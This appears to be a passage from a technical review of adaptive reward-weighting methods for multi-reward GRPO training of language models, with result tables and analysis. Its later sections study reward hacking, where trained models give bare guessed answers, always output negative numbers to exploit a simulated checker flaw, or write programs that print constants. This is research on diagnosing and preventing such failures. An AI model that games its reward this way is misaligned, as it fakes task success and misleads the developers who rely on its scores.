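The main experiment combined this length reward with a correctness reward and, in two of the three configurations, a format reward. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, sampling four responses per prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 sampled answers to each test problem.

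| Benchmark | 7B, three rewards: GDPO | SA-MRPO | 3B, two rewards: GDPO | SA-MRPO | 3B, three rewards: GDPO | SA-MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 11.5 | 16.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| Minerva | 24.2 | 24.8 | 16.2 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| AMC23 | 44.6 | 43.5 | 33.2 | 34.9 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| MATH500 | 64.2 | 67.7 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 58.9 | 59.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 25.3 | 26.1 | 20.6 | 19.3 | 20.6 | 20.0 |

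SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but produced slightly more overlong responses in most of them. The average gains in the three configurations were 1.8, 1.1 and 1.3 points. Each method had only one training run per configuration, so the 15 comparisons come from three pairs of runs. A run that happened to go well would raise accuracy on several benchmarks at once, so the 12 wins are weaker evidence than they would be if the comparisons were independent.

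Testing different exponents gives some further support. With the 3B model and two rewards, average accuracy on the five benchmarks was 26.4% at $\gamma=0$, and 27.5%, 28.0%, 27.8% and 27.6% at $\gamma=0.25$, $0.5$, $0.75$ and $1$. All four runs with a positive exponent beat GDPO, so the gain probably does not come from one lucky SA-MRPO run, but it could come from an unlucky GDPO run, because all four comparisons use the same one. Among positive exponents, the exact value seems to matter little on this task.

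A coding experiment rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed and for running without errors. SA-MRPO's pass rate was 0.6, 1.4 and 2.3 points higher than GDPO's on three test sets and lower on the fourth.

### The coefficient of variation

SAW measures a component's spread relative to its average. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and each component's weight is its share of the total:

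$$w_k=\frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_j\mathrm{CV}_j},\qquad \mathrm{CV}_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}.$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are computed over the whole batch, not one group. For a reward of 0 or 1 with pass rate $p$, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. It is 4.4 at a pass rate of 5%, 1 at 50% and 0.23 at 95%, so the weight falls as the reward saturates.

The coefficient has no upper limit, which makes the rule sensitive to very rare successes. Suppose a batch has 64 groups of eight responses, only one of the 512 responses is correct, and half are well formatted. Accuracy's coefficient is 22.6 and format's is 1, so accuracy gets 96% of the weight. If SAW applies these weights to separately normalised advantages, about 89% of the batch's total squared advantage comes from the group with the correct answer, even if that answer was a guess. If that answer had been wrong, accuracy's standard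 deviation and weight would both be zero.

*SAW* describes two versions, which differ more than the paper suggests. One applies the weights to GDPO's normalised advantages. The other applies them to the raw rewards before GRPO adds and normalises them, so a component's influence depends on its weight times its standard deviation. That product is proportional to $\sigma_k^2/\mu_k$, which equals the headroom, $1-p$, for a binary reward with pass rate $p$. If each group has about the same pass rates as the batch, the GRPO version therefore divides influence in the same way as SA-MRPO with $\gamma=1$. As with GRPO generally, the weight cancels in groups where only one component varies.

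The coefficient for the whole batch can also be high when no group is mixed. Accuracy then gains weight without affecting the advantages.

The coefficient requires positive scores, so SAW first subtracts the lowest possible score from rewards that can be zero or negative. This lowers the weight of a reward when responses never score near the bottom of its scale. Suppose correctness can range from −3 to 3, but 30% of responses score 3 and the rest score 0. After the shift, the scores are 6 and 3 and the coefficient is 0.35. If the lowest possible score were 0, the coefficient would be 1.53. Against a format reward with a 50% pass rate, the same responses would give correctness 26% of the weight on the −3 to 3 scale and 60% on the scale that starts at 0. SAW's developers list this effect as a limitation but found that it did not change the ranking of components in their experiments.

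The tests of SAW on tool calling used Qwen2.5 models, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a binary format reward. The table gives overall accuracy in percent on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

| Model and algorithm | Equal weights | Influence rule | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 32.55 | 33.41 | 33.53 |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 33.82 | 33.93 | 34.02 |
| 3B, GRPO | 36.27 | 35.60 | 36.35 |
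| 3B, GDPO | 35.58 | 36.43 | 36.62 |

SAW had the highest accuracy in every row, but it beat equal weights by only 0.1 to 1.0 points. Each figure averages four evaluations of the trained model, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. The clearest result is that SAW did at least as well as the influence rule with a small fraction of the extra computation.

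On a second task, summarising Reddit posts, a language model judge scored the summaries from 0 to 10 for quality and conciseness. SAW raised quality from 8.71 to 9.15 under GRPO and from 9.10 to 9.35 under GDPO, while conciseness rose by 0.16 and 0.02 respectively. The same judge provided the training rewards and the final scores, so these figures measure how well the trained model satisfied that judge.

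### DVAO and the summed reward

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, give more weight to components whose scores vary more within a group, because they take a wider spread as a stronger learning signal. The name refers to variance, but the formula uses the standard deviation:

$$\tilde w_k=\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sum_j w_j\sigma_j}.$$

DVAO applies these weights to separately normalised advantages. Multiplying a component's normalised advantage by $\sigma_k$ cancels the division by $\sigma_k$ in the normalisation, which gives

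$$\sum_k\tilde w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}=\frac{\sum_k w_k(r_{k,i}-\mu_k)}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}=\frac{\sigma}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}\,A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage for the weighted sum and $\sigma$ is that sum's standard deviation. Jiang and colleagues use this identity to prove that DVAO's advantages are never larger than GRPO's. It also means that, within a group, DVAO has exactly the same preferences between responses as GRPO on the summed reward. Like CorrGRPO, it changes only how much each group counts.

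With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, DVAO multiplies GRPO's advantages in the first group of four responses by 0.85, which lowers the correct response's advantage from 1.63 to 1.39. The factor is 1 in groups where only format varies, so the format weight still cancels out.

The factor is smallest when the rewards conflict. Suppose two of four responses are correct but long, and the other two are short but wrong. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for brevity, GRPO gives the correct responses an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1, while DVAO gives them 0.4 and −0.4. The model still learns to prefer the correct answers, but a prompt affects training less when accuracy and brevity conflict than when they agree.

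Jiang and colleagues trained each model for 500 steps with equal starting weights and groups of 16. The auxiliary reward was for staying within 4,000 tokens in mathematics and for correct format in tool calling. Each cell shows average accuracy, then the share of responses that met the length or format requirement, both in percent.

| Model and task | GRPO on the sum | Separate normalisation, no batch step | GDPO | DVAO |
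|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 39.0 / 96.4 | 38.8 / 96.2 | 13.4 / 97.8 | 42.2 / 99.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 46.3 / 98.7 | 45.4 / 98.8 | 14.7 / 100.0 | 47.5 / 99.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tool calling | 51.0 / 60.5 | 53.5 / 64.7 | 52.7 / 65.9 | 56.7 / 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool calling | 58.4 / 76.4 | 44.3 / 68.0 | 60.1 / 68.1 | 63.0 / 79.2 |

DVAO was the most accurate of these methods in every row. Its lead over GRPO on the sum, 1.2 to 5.6 points, is surprisingly large given that the two methods agree within every group. Giving less weight to prompts with conflicting rewards may help, but the table reports only one checkpoint per method, and some other results suggest individual runs were unreliable.

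DVAO's lead over GDPO in mathematics probably reflects two failed GDPO runs more than a general difference between the methods. GDPO differs from separate normalisation only in the batch step, which multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number, yet its accuracy was more than 25 points lower. Both GDPO models ended well below their accuracy before training, which was 25.8% for the smaller model and 33.3% for the larger one. The batch step can enlarge noisy updates late in training, which could make a run unstable, but Liu and colleagues saw no such collapse, and none appeared in the SA-MRPO experiments.

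### Three rules applied to the same scores

The next table applies the three rules to pairs of binary rewards. It gives the accuracy reward's share of the weight on separately normalised advantages, assuming that the starting weights are equal and that each group has the same pass rates as the batch.

| Average scores | Headroom (SA-MRPO, $\gamma=1$) | Coefficient of variation (SAW) | Standard deviation (DVAO) |
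|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.30, format 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy 0.90, brevity 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy 0.05, brevity 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.30 |

All three rules favour accuracy in the first row, the situation they were designed for. In the second row, accuracy is nearly mastered and all three move weight to brevity. In the third, accuracy is very low, and only DVAO moves weight away from it.

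The pattern holds for any pair of binary rewards. SA-MRPO and SAW give accuracy less than half the weight whenever its average is higher than the other component's. DVAO does so whenever accuracy's pass rate is further from 50% than the other component's, so a primary objective can lose weight because it is nearly mastered or because it is very hard. If accuracy and the other component are uncorrelated, each one's share of the advantage's variance depends on the square of its weight, which makes the shares more unequal than the weights. Under DVAO, accuracy then accounts for 82%, 27% and 16% of the variance in the three rows.

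Moving weight away from accuracy when it is at 0.90 may be a mistake. Raising accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 would halve the number of wrong answers, and a developer whose main goal is correctness may value that more than shorter responses. But SA-MRPO with $\gamma=1$ would give brevity six times the weight of accuracy. Lowering the exponent to $\gamma=0.25$ reduces the imbalance and gives accuracy a 0.39 share of the weight. The developer can also set unequal starting weights, which all three methods allow. In the second row, accuracy needs a starting weight of 0.86 to keep half the final weight under SA-MRPO with $\gamma=1$, and 0.62 under DVAO.

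In the tool-calling experiment in *SAW*, the primary objective, correctness, saturated before the auxiliary format reward. Under equal weights, correctness levelled off at around step 25 to 30. Format stayed near zero while correctness was rising, then began to improve quickly. The coefficient of variation fell almost to zero for correctness but stayed much higher for format for most of the run, so a rule based on that coefficient moves weight from correctness to format.

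When SAW set the weights under GRPO, format reached its plateau sooner and the correctness curve hardly changed. Shifting weight to format did no visible harm, probably because correctness had little variation left for its weight to act on. But the 1.5B model trained this way scored only 33.5% on the leaderboard, partly because it failed almost all the multi-turn tasks. The coefficient does not measure how much a reward can still improve. If every response scores 4 out of 10, the coefficient is zero, even though 60% of the possible score is still missing.

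*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* compares all three rules with GDPO on a task similar to the one in the first row. It trained a 7B model that DeepSeek derived from DeepSeek-R1, using rewards for correctness and length. The length reward was highest for responses up to 1,024 tokens and fell to zero at 2,048. The table gives means, with standard deviations between runs for accuracy and correctness.

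| Method | Accuracy on four benchmarks | Average length in tokens | Correctness on DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 | 0.327 ± 0.004 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 | 0.448 ± 0.005 |
| DVAO | 40.0% ± 2.2 | 508 | 0.452 ± 0.009 |
| SAW, GDPO version | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 | 0.510 ± 0.006 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.75$ | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 | 0.533 ± 0.008 |

DVAO was no better than GDPO here, unlike in Jiang and colleagues' mathematics results. SA-MRPO and SAW were clearly more accurate than both. They differed from each other by 2.5 points on the four benchmarks, but this is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, since SA-MRPO had two runs in that evaluation and SAW had three. The evidence from DeepScaleR is stronger, because both methods had three runs there and the difference was about four times its standard error.

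SA-MRPO's average also hides a large loss on the hardest benchmark, AIME24, where accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 28.3%, while accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60.0% to 77.0%. SA-MRPO still had the smallest drop on AIME24, since accuracy fell by at least 24 points under every other method.

The experiment also does not show whether the weights have to change during training. SA-MRPO and SAW produced responses about 70% longer than GDPO and DVAO did, so part of their higher accuracy may come from giving the length reward less weight. At SA-MRPO's final DeepScaleR scores of 0.533 for correctness and 0.923 for length, the rule gives correctness about 79% of the weight. Running GDPO with fixed weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for length would show how much of the gain comes from the lower weight on length alone.

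### Rules based on progress

Other methods look at how quickly a reward is changing. Ichihara and Jinnai (2025), in *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, reduce the weight of a reward that is rising fast, because rapid gains may come from an easy shortcut. Their method, AW-GRPO, fits a line to each reward's recent scores, takes its slope $\hat s_k$, and updates the weight by

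$$w_k\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(w_k\exp(-\eta\hat s_k),\,w_{\min},\,w_{\max}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and the clip keeps the weight between two limits. It then rescales the weights to sum to one.

When a reward stops rising, its slope is zero and its weight stops falling, whether or not the reward has reached its maximum. Over a run, the slopes add up to roughly the total rise in the reward, so the weight depends on how much the reward has risen rather than how much it can still rise. If accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.70 and format from 0.80 to 0.99, accuracy loses more weight because it has improved more, even though it still has far more room to improve. The rule works as intended when the auxiliary reward starts low and rises quickly.

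GRPO with equal weights was tested against AW-GRPO on translating English into readable Japanese, with three runs per method. GRPO raised readability from 0.70 to 0.86 but lowered BLEURT, which measures translation accuracy, from 0.66 to 0.63. As in the MO-GRPO experiments, it had learned to exploit the readability score by writing text that was not Japanese. AW-GRPO raised readability to 0.80 and kept BLEURT at 0.66. A GPT-4o-mini judge chose AW-GRPO's translations over GRPO's in 74.5% of comparisons. AW-GRPO's average weights during training were 0.69 for BLEURT and 0.31 for readability, with little variation between runs, but Ichihara and Jinnai do not compare AW-GRPO with fixed weights at those values.

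Another test of AW-GRPO used advertising text, with rewards for similarity to an expert's text and for variety, and penalties for breaking format rules. AW-GRPO reduced the number of outputs with the wrong length from 50 to 34 out of 2,500. When a rule requiring certain keywords was added, the difference almost disappeared, with 75 violations for GRPO and 72 for AW-GRPO.

Zhi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, do the opposite and give more weight to rewards that are improving. They reason that a rising score shows where the model is currently able to learn. For each reward, they track a running mean $\mu$ and a running standard deviation $\sigma$, and define the gain at step $t$ as

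$$Q_t=(\mu_t-\beta\sigma_t)-(\mu_{t-1}-\beta\sigma_{t-1}).$$

The second term in each bracket discounts noisy scores. The rule then multiplies each weight by $\exp(\eta Q_t)$ and rescales the weights to sum to one.

This rule is meant to move weight towards rewards with room to improve, but in the long run it may favour the rewards that already score highest. If each gain covers the whole period since the last weight update, the gains add up to the change in $\mu-\beta\sigma$ over the run, which equals its current value because the running statistics start at zero. The reward with the highest current score, after the discount for noise, then has the largest weight. If accuracy scores 0.30 and format scores 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, Zhi and colleagues' step size of 3 with no discount for noise would give accuracy only 12% of the weight. SA-MRPO with $\gamma=1$ would give it 93%. Zhi and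 colleagues' algorithm updates the weights every fourth step, and if it counts only the gain at that step, the drift towards high scores is weaker.

The SPARD experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B on general conversations, with a language model scoring eight qualities of each response. Compared with equal weights, SPARD raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 48.5 to 50.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.2 to 63.7 for Qwen3-8B. But SPARD also gives more weight to categories of training data that separate good responses from bad ones on the currently favoured rewards, so these gains do not isolate the effect of the reward weights.

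AW-GRPO and SPARD both beat equal weights, although they respond to progress in opposite ways. They were tested on different tasks, and each approach may suit its own. Still, these results make it hard to treat a gain over equal weights as evidence for the reasoning behind a particular rule.

*DRBO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule of each kind. Both rules first standardise each reward against a reference sample of its scores. The inverse rule makes a reward's weight proportional to one divided by its average standardised score plus 1, with a bonus added to the score for rewards that the algorithm has sampled less often. Standardising removes the distance to the maximum, so a low value means that a reward is low compared with the reference sample, not that it is far from its maximum.

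The delta version gives more weight to rewards whose running average has recently increased, but its sampling bonus can easily outweigh that increase. After 100 samples, a reward sampled 30 times has a bonus 0.04 higher than one sampled 35 times. The formula divides this difference by a temperature of 0.01 before exponentiating, which makes the first reward's weight about 61 times the second's. A score half a standard deviation above its running average would multiply the reward's weight by only about 1.6. As training goes on, the rule may therefore mostly even out how often it samples each reward.

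On a task that requires answers with citations, the results stayed close to those with equal weights. For Llama-2-7B, the average score on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, was 46.1 with equal weights, 47.1 with the inverse version and 47.6 with the delta version. On ELI5, which asks for long explanations, the scores were 32.6, 31.7 and 32.6, in the same order.

### Rules with a target for each reward

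A developer can also decide in advance how good each component needs to be. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 14-billion-parameter model to compare other models' answers by writing out a discussion between several imagined judges. It uses four rewards, one for the verdict and three for the discussion's quality, efficiency and format. The format reward saturated after about 50 steps, while the others kept improving.

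Their rule, AdaReward, gives each reward a target $\rho_k$ and compares it with the batch average $\bar r_k$:

$$\tilde w_k=w_k\big(1+a\,(\rho_k-\bar r_k)\big),\qquad w_k\leftarrow\beta w_k+(1-\beta)\tilde w_k.$$

The coefficient $a$ is larger when a reward is below its target than when it is above, so weights rise faster than they fall. AdaReward also clips $\tilde w_k$ to each reward's minimum and maximum before the second step, which smooths the change.

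The targets let the developer protect a primary objective that is nearly mastered. Accuracy at 0.90 with a target of 0.95 would keep gaining weight, while a brevity reward at 0.40 with a target of 0.40 would not. The minimum weight works like the floor proposed earlier for FedMOA. But the update depends on the gap at every step, so if a reward can't reach its target, its weight keeps growing until it hits the maximum. CTWA's covariance targets cause the same problem, and CTWA has no maximum weight to stop the growth.

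With GDPO, adaptive weights raised accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 85.0% to 87.5% on RM-Bench, two tests of how well a model picks the better answer. With GRPO, they raised accuracy from 87.5% to 90.0% on RewardBench and from 84.0% to 85.6% on RM-Bench. Qian and colleagues also report a separate ablation in which replacing adaptive weights with fixed ones lowered accuracy by 1.7 and 2.3 points, close to the GDPO differences of 1.6 and 2.6. The developers chose targets and limits for each reward in the adaptive rule, so part of the benefit may come from their preferences.

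## Neglect of the primary objective, and rewards gated on it

The rules described so far change how much an auxiliary reward counts, but a wrong answer can still earn that reward by being short, fast or well formatted. If earning it is easier than solving the problem, training can end in auxiliary takeover, where the auxiliary reward approaches its maximum and performance on the primary objective collapses. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study this failure in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. In one experiment, they gave equal weight to a reward for correct answers and a reward for responses under 200 tokens. The model learned to skip the working and put a guessed number into an answer template, using about nine tokens.

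### A model with three actions

Li and colleagues analyse a single prompt with a primary and an auxiliary reward, each either 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions, whose outcomes have these probabilities:

| Action | Both rewards | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Auxiliary-favouring | $\eta$ | $1-\eta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Primary-favouring | $\eta$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

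A bare guess is an auxiliary-favouring action, since it is always short and occasionally right, while a full solution is a primary-favouring one. The number $\eta$ measures how compatible the two rewards are, and $\rho$ is the chance that an attempt at the primary objective succeeds when it does not earn both rewards.

Their theorem covers symmetric aggregation, meaning any way of combining the rewards that gives the same score if the two are swapped. The score must also be higher for one reward than for none, and at least as high for both as for one. Equal weights meet these conditions. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1, the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action approaches 1 under GRPO, whatever the starting probabilities. Its expected score exceeds that of the primary-favouring action by

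$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big],$$

where $f$ is the combined score. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the difference is only 9% of the value of a single reward, but it still decides the outcome.

The proof compares the two actions using the same random draws. With probability $\eta$, each earns both rewards. Otherwise, the auxiliary-favouring action always earns one reward, while the primary-favouring action earns one with probability $\rho$ and none the rest of the time. The auxiliary-favouring action therefore never scores lower. A response's GRPO advantage never falls when its score rises and the other responses' scores stay the same, so the auxiliary-favouring action has the higher average advantage.

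It does not necessarily gain ground at every step, however. If $\pi_j$ is the probability of action $j$, $m_j$ its average advantage and $\alpha$ the step size, the average change in the action's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is $\alpha\pi_jm_j$. The logit of a common action with a modest advantage can therefore grow faster than that of a rare action with a larger advantage. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the initial probabilities are 0.5 for the null action, 0.05 for the auxiliary-favouring action and 0.45 for the primary-favouring action. The primary-favouring action gains at first. Once the null action has almost disappeared, the advantages of the other two must average to about zero, so the primary-favouring action's advantage turns negative and it loses ground.

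The theorem replaces each random update with its average over all possible groups, and it leaves out clipping and any penalty for drifting from a reference model. It also describes a limit that a real run may never reach. The example above took 10,235 updates to bring the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action to 99%, and another example with $\rho=0.5$ and $\eta=0.8$ took about a million.

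The choice of actions matters more than these simplifications. The auxiliary-favouring action has the highest expected score by construction, so the theorem mainly shows that neither GRPO's normalisation nor a good starting policy stops training from finding it. The model also assumes that these two actions earn both rewards equally often. Suppose instead that guesses are right 10% of the time, and that another action, a concise solution, earns both rewards 70% of the time and neither otherwise. Equal weights of 0.5 would then favour the concise solution, which would average 0.7 against 0.55 for the guess. The theorem does not cover cases like this, where another action earns both rewards much more often than the auxiliary-favouring one.

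Whether the result counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. Li and colleagues use the term when the policy that maximises the combined score does worse on the true goal than some other policy. If only correctness matters, this happens whenever $\rho$ is above zero. If the true goal is a weighted sum with weights $w_P$ and $w_A$ for the primary and auxiliary rewards, it happens when $\rho w_P>w_A$. The result would not be reward hacking for a developer who valued brevity as much as correctness.

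### Why a small weight may not help

Unequal weights are not symmetric, so the theorem does not rule them out. But GRPO's normalization can cancel a small auxiliary weight, as in the earlier group of four wrong answers. If one of eight responses earns only the auxiliary reward and the others earn nothing, its advantage is 2.65 whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.001. Groups with no correct answer are common when the primary objective is hard. If every response had a 5% chance of being correct, 66% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer, and a small weight would not reduce the advantage of short or well-formatted responses in those groups.

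Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight has to be in their model when no response can earn both rewards. For $\rho$ of 0.75 or more, any auxiliary weight below the primary weight led to the primary-favouring action. At $\rho=0.5$, the auxiliary weight had to be less than 0.52 times the primary weight if the policy started out mostly choosing the primary-favouring action, and less than 0.29 times if it started out mostly choosing the auxiliary-favouring one. At $\rho=0.3$, the limit from the first starting point was 0.21, and from the second, every ratio they tried failed, down to 0.001. These results are numerical rather than proven, and are for groups of eight.

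If GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, the limit on the ratio is $\rho$ from any starting point. A ratio of 0.1 would then be safe on any prompt with $\rho$ above 0.1. Li and colleagues tested this version of GRPO on language models only with equal weights, so they did not try the combination their analysis favours.

### Short answers and negative answers in mathematics

The main experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 500 steps on hard problems from Big-Math. Correctness was the primary reward. In the brevity test, the auxiliary reward went to responses under 200 tokens. In the negative-answer test, it went to responses with a final answer below zero, which imitates a flaw in the program that checks answers. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution, so a response could rarely earn both rewards.

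The table gives pass@4, the share of 1,498 held-out problems for which at least one of four sampled answers was correct. The Lagrangian method adjusts the auxiliary weight during training and lowers it once more than half of the responses receive the auxiliary reward. The gated reward credits the auxiliary property only when the answer is correct.

| Training reward | Brevity, 4B | Brevity, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B |
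|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
| Paid only for both together | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 | 0.387 |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Gated reward | 0.581 | 0.453 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

In the 4B brevity test, every method except the gated reward and correctness-only training ended up producing responses of about nine tokens. MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately, did no better than the others, scoring 0.217. The gated model averaged 175 tokens, compared with 310 for the model trained only on correctness.

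An auxiliary weight of 0.1 kept the negative-answer reward from dominating training in the 4B model but not in the 1.7B model, which gave negative answers 99.9% of the time. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the shift to negative answers, but accuracy on single answers always ended at 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 for correctness-only training. The larger model may have avoided this shift because it learned to solve the problems faster. Starting accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since the 4B model's was slightly lower.

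The collapse under equal weights is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment also included a logarithmic combination of the rewards, which is mathematically equivalent to equal weights under GRPO when both rewards are binary. It therefore served as a repeat run, and it collapsed in the same way in all four settings.

With equal weights, the collapsed policy scores higher than the correctness-only model. In the 4B brevity test, the collapsed policy was correct 20.7% of the time and always short, for an average of 0.60. The correctness-only model was correct 50.3% of the time and short 19.9% of the time, for an average of 0.35. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the collapsed policy scores 0.28 and the correctness-only model 0.47, so training failed to find the better policy and ended far below the best available score on its own objective. Only the equal-weight result fits Li and colleagues'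 definition of hacking.

The 512-token limit on responses probably contributed to that failure. The untrained 4B model averaged 497 tokens, so many of its solutions must have been cut off before the answer. It was correct only 4.9% of the time, whereas the collapsed model's bare guesses were correct about 20% of the time. Early in training, guessing therefore earned more correctness reward than unfinished reasoning. This would also explain why rewarding only responses that were both correct and short did not prevent the collapse. Correctness-only training avoided it, perhaps because longer solutions that finished in time earned as much reward as lucky guesses.

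Tests on other models fit this explanation. Before training, Li and colleagues measured a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 5.0% accuracy with a limit of 512 tokens and 67.8% with a limit of 8,192. They then trained it with a limit of 4,096 tokens, rewarding correctness and responses under 512 tokens. With equal weights on the two rewards, response length fell to about nine tokens early in training, recovered, and then kept fluctuating. Final accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 70.8% when only correctness was rewarded and 66.3% with the gated reward.

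The brevity results were also more mixed on two Llama models that already solved about half of their training problems. With equal weights, the 3B model ended up giving bare answers, but the 8B model kept an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62. With the gated reward, accuracy reached 0.657 on the 3B model and 0.627 on the 8B model, well below the 0.766 that both models reached with correctness alone. The Lagrangian method kept accuracy above 0.6 on both models.

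Starting with a more accurate model did not prevent the negative-answer reward from lowering accuracy. With equal weights, pass@4 fell from 0.811 to 0.081 on the 3B Llama model and from 0.873 to 0.075 on the 8B model, while with the gated reward it rose to about 0.935 on both. A model that always answers with a negative number earns the negative-answer reward every time, so with equal weights it scores higher than even a fairly accurate model.

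### Fast programs that do nothing

The programming experiments used problems whose reference solutions take at least 10 milliseconds on a large input. One auxiliary reward was for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do. The other was for programs that ran in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. The figures are pass@4 on 185 held-out problems.

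| Training reward | Under 60 ms, 1.7B | Under 60 ms, 4B | Under 3 ms, 1.7B | Under 3 ms, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.176 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.325 | 0.593 |
| Equal weights | 0.096 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| Gated reward | 0.355 | 0.595 | 0.335 | 0.585 |

Under equal weights, models wrote programs that printed a constant without reading the input. With 185 problems, the standard error of a result near 0.6 is about 0.04, so the gated reward and correctness-only training are indistinguishable here. The gated 4B model wrote correct programs that ran faster than the reference solution in 21.5% of attempts, compared with 16.4% for correctness-only training. The model trained with equal weights reached 20.1%, though it solved far fewer problems overall. Gating did not increase the share of correct and fast programs for the 1.7B model.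 Li and colleagues did not report results for unequal weights or the Lagrangian method on these tasks.

All the auxiliary rewards in the study were synthetic. Li and colleagues chose them so that they knew in advance whether a correct response could also earn the auxiliary reward. This design makes the cause of each collapse clear but gives little idea of how often ordinary auxiliary rewards cause one. A format reward, for example, need not conflict with correctness, because the model is still free to reason inside the required tags.

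### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li and colleagues call their gated method Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). It multiplies all credit by one reward, the anchor. With correctness $R_P$ as the anchor and a single auxiliary reward $R_A$, the training reward is

$$R_{\text{TAG}}=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda=1$, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. With several auxiliary rewards, each has its own $\lambda$, and the formula adds up the bonuses.

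Suppose a group of eight has one correct short response, one correct long one, four wrong short ones and two wrong long ones. The GRPO advantages are:

| Response | Equal weights | TAG, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.88 | 2.33 |
| Correct and long | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Wrong and short | 0.21 | −0.54 |
| Wrong and long | −1.46 | −0.54 |

Equal weights encourage each of the four short wrong answers in the group exactly as much as a long correct one, whereas TAG discourages every wrong answer.

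A second theorem shows that, with the primary reward as the anchor, the averaged GRPO updates lead to the primary-favouring action from any starting point. It assumes $\rho>0$, $\eta<1$ and $\lambda>0$. A response that earns only the auxiliary reward now has the lowest possible score, so its advantage is never positive, while the primary-favouring action has a higher average advantage than the other two. The rest of the proof is the same as the earlier one with the two actions swapped. The proof also works for $\lambda=0$, which is training on correctness alone. The result therefore shows that the bonus does no harm in this model, but not that it makes correct answers shorter.

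TAG chooses the anchor by training a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measuring how far each copy moves from the original. The reward whose copy moved least becomes the anchor. The reasoning is that learning a shortcut, such as always giving the same negative number, requires a large change because the original model would almost never do this.

The measure is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence per token. It averages how much more probable text written by the trained copy is under the copy than under the original model. The forward divergence uses text written by the original model, which almost never contains the shortcut. Li and colleagues give an example with two bell curves, in which they move 5% of the probability to a new peak six standard deviations away. The forward divergence is 0.05 and the reverse divergence is 0.70. Moving the peak further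 away increases the reverse divergence but hardly changes the forward one.

In experiments on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, the auxiliary rewards moved the model between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, so TAG always selected correctness as the anchor. With the forward divergence, it would have selected brevity for the 4B model. But a small change does not show that a reward is trustworthy. Training only on a format reward that the model already earns on nearly every response would barely change the model, so that reward could become the anchor, and wrong but well-formatted answers would still earn credit. A reward that no response ever earns would not move the model at all, and as an anchor it would reduce every score to zero. Developers who know which reward is primary can avoid both problems by naming the anchor themselves.

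Naming the primary objective also makes the trial runs unnecessary. Each trial run used batches of 32 for 300 steps, while the main run used batches of 256 for 500 steps, so a trial run needed about 7.5% as much sampled data.

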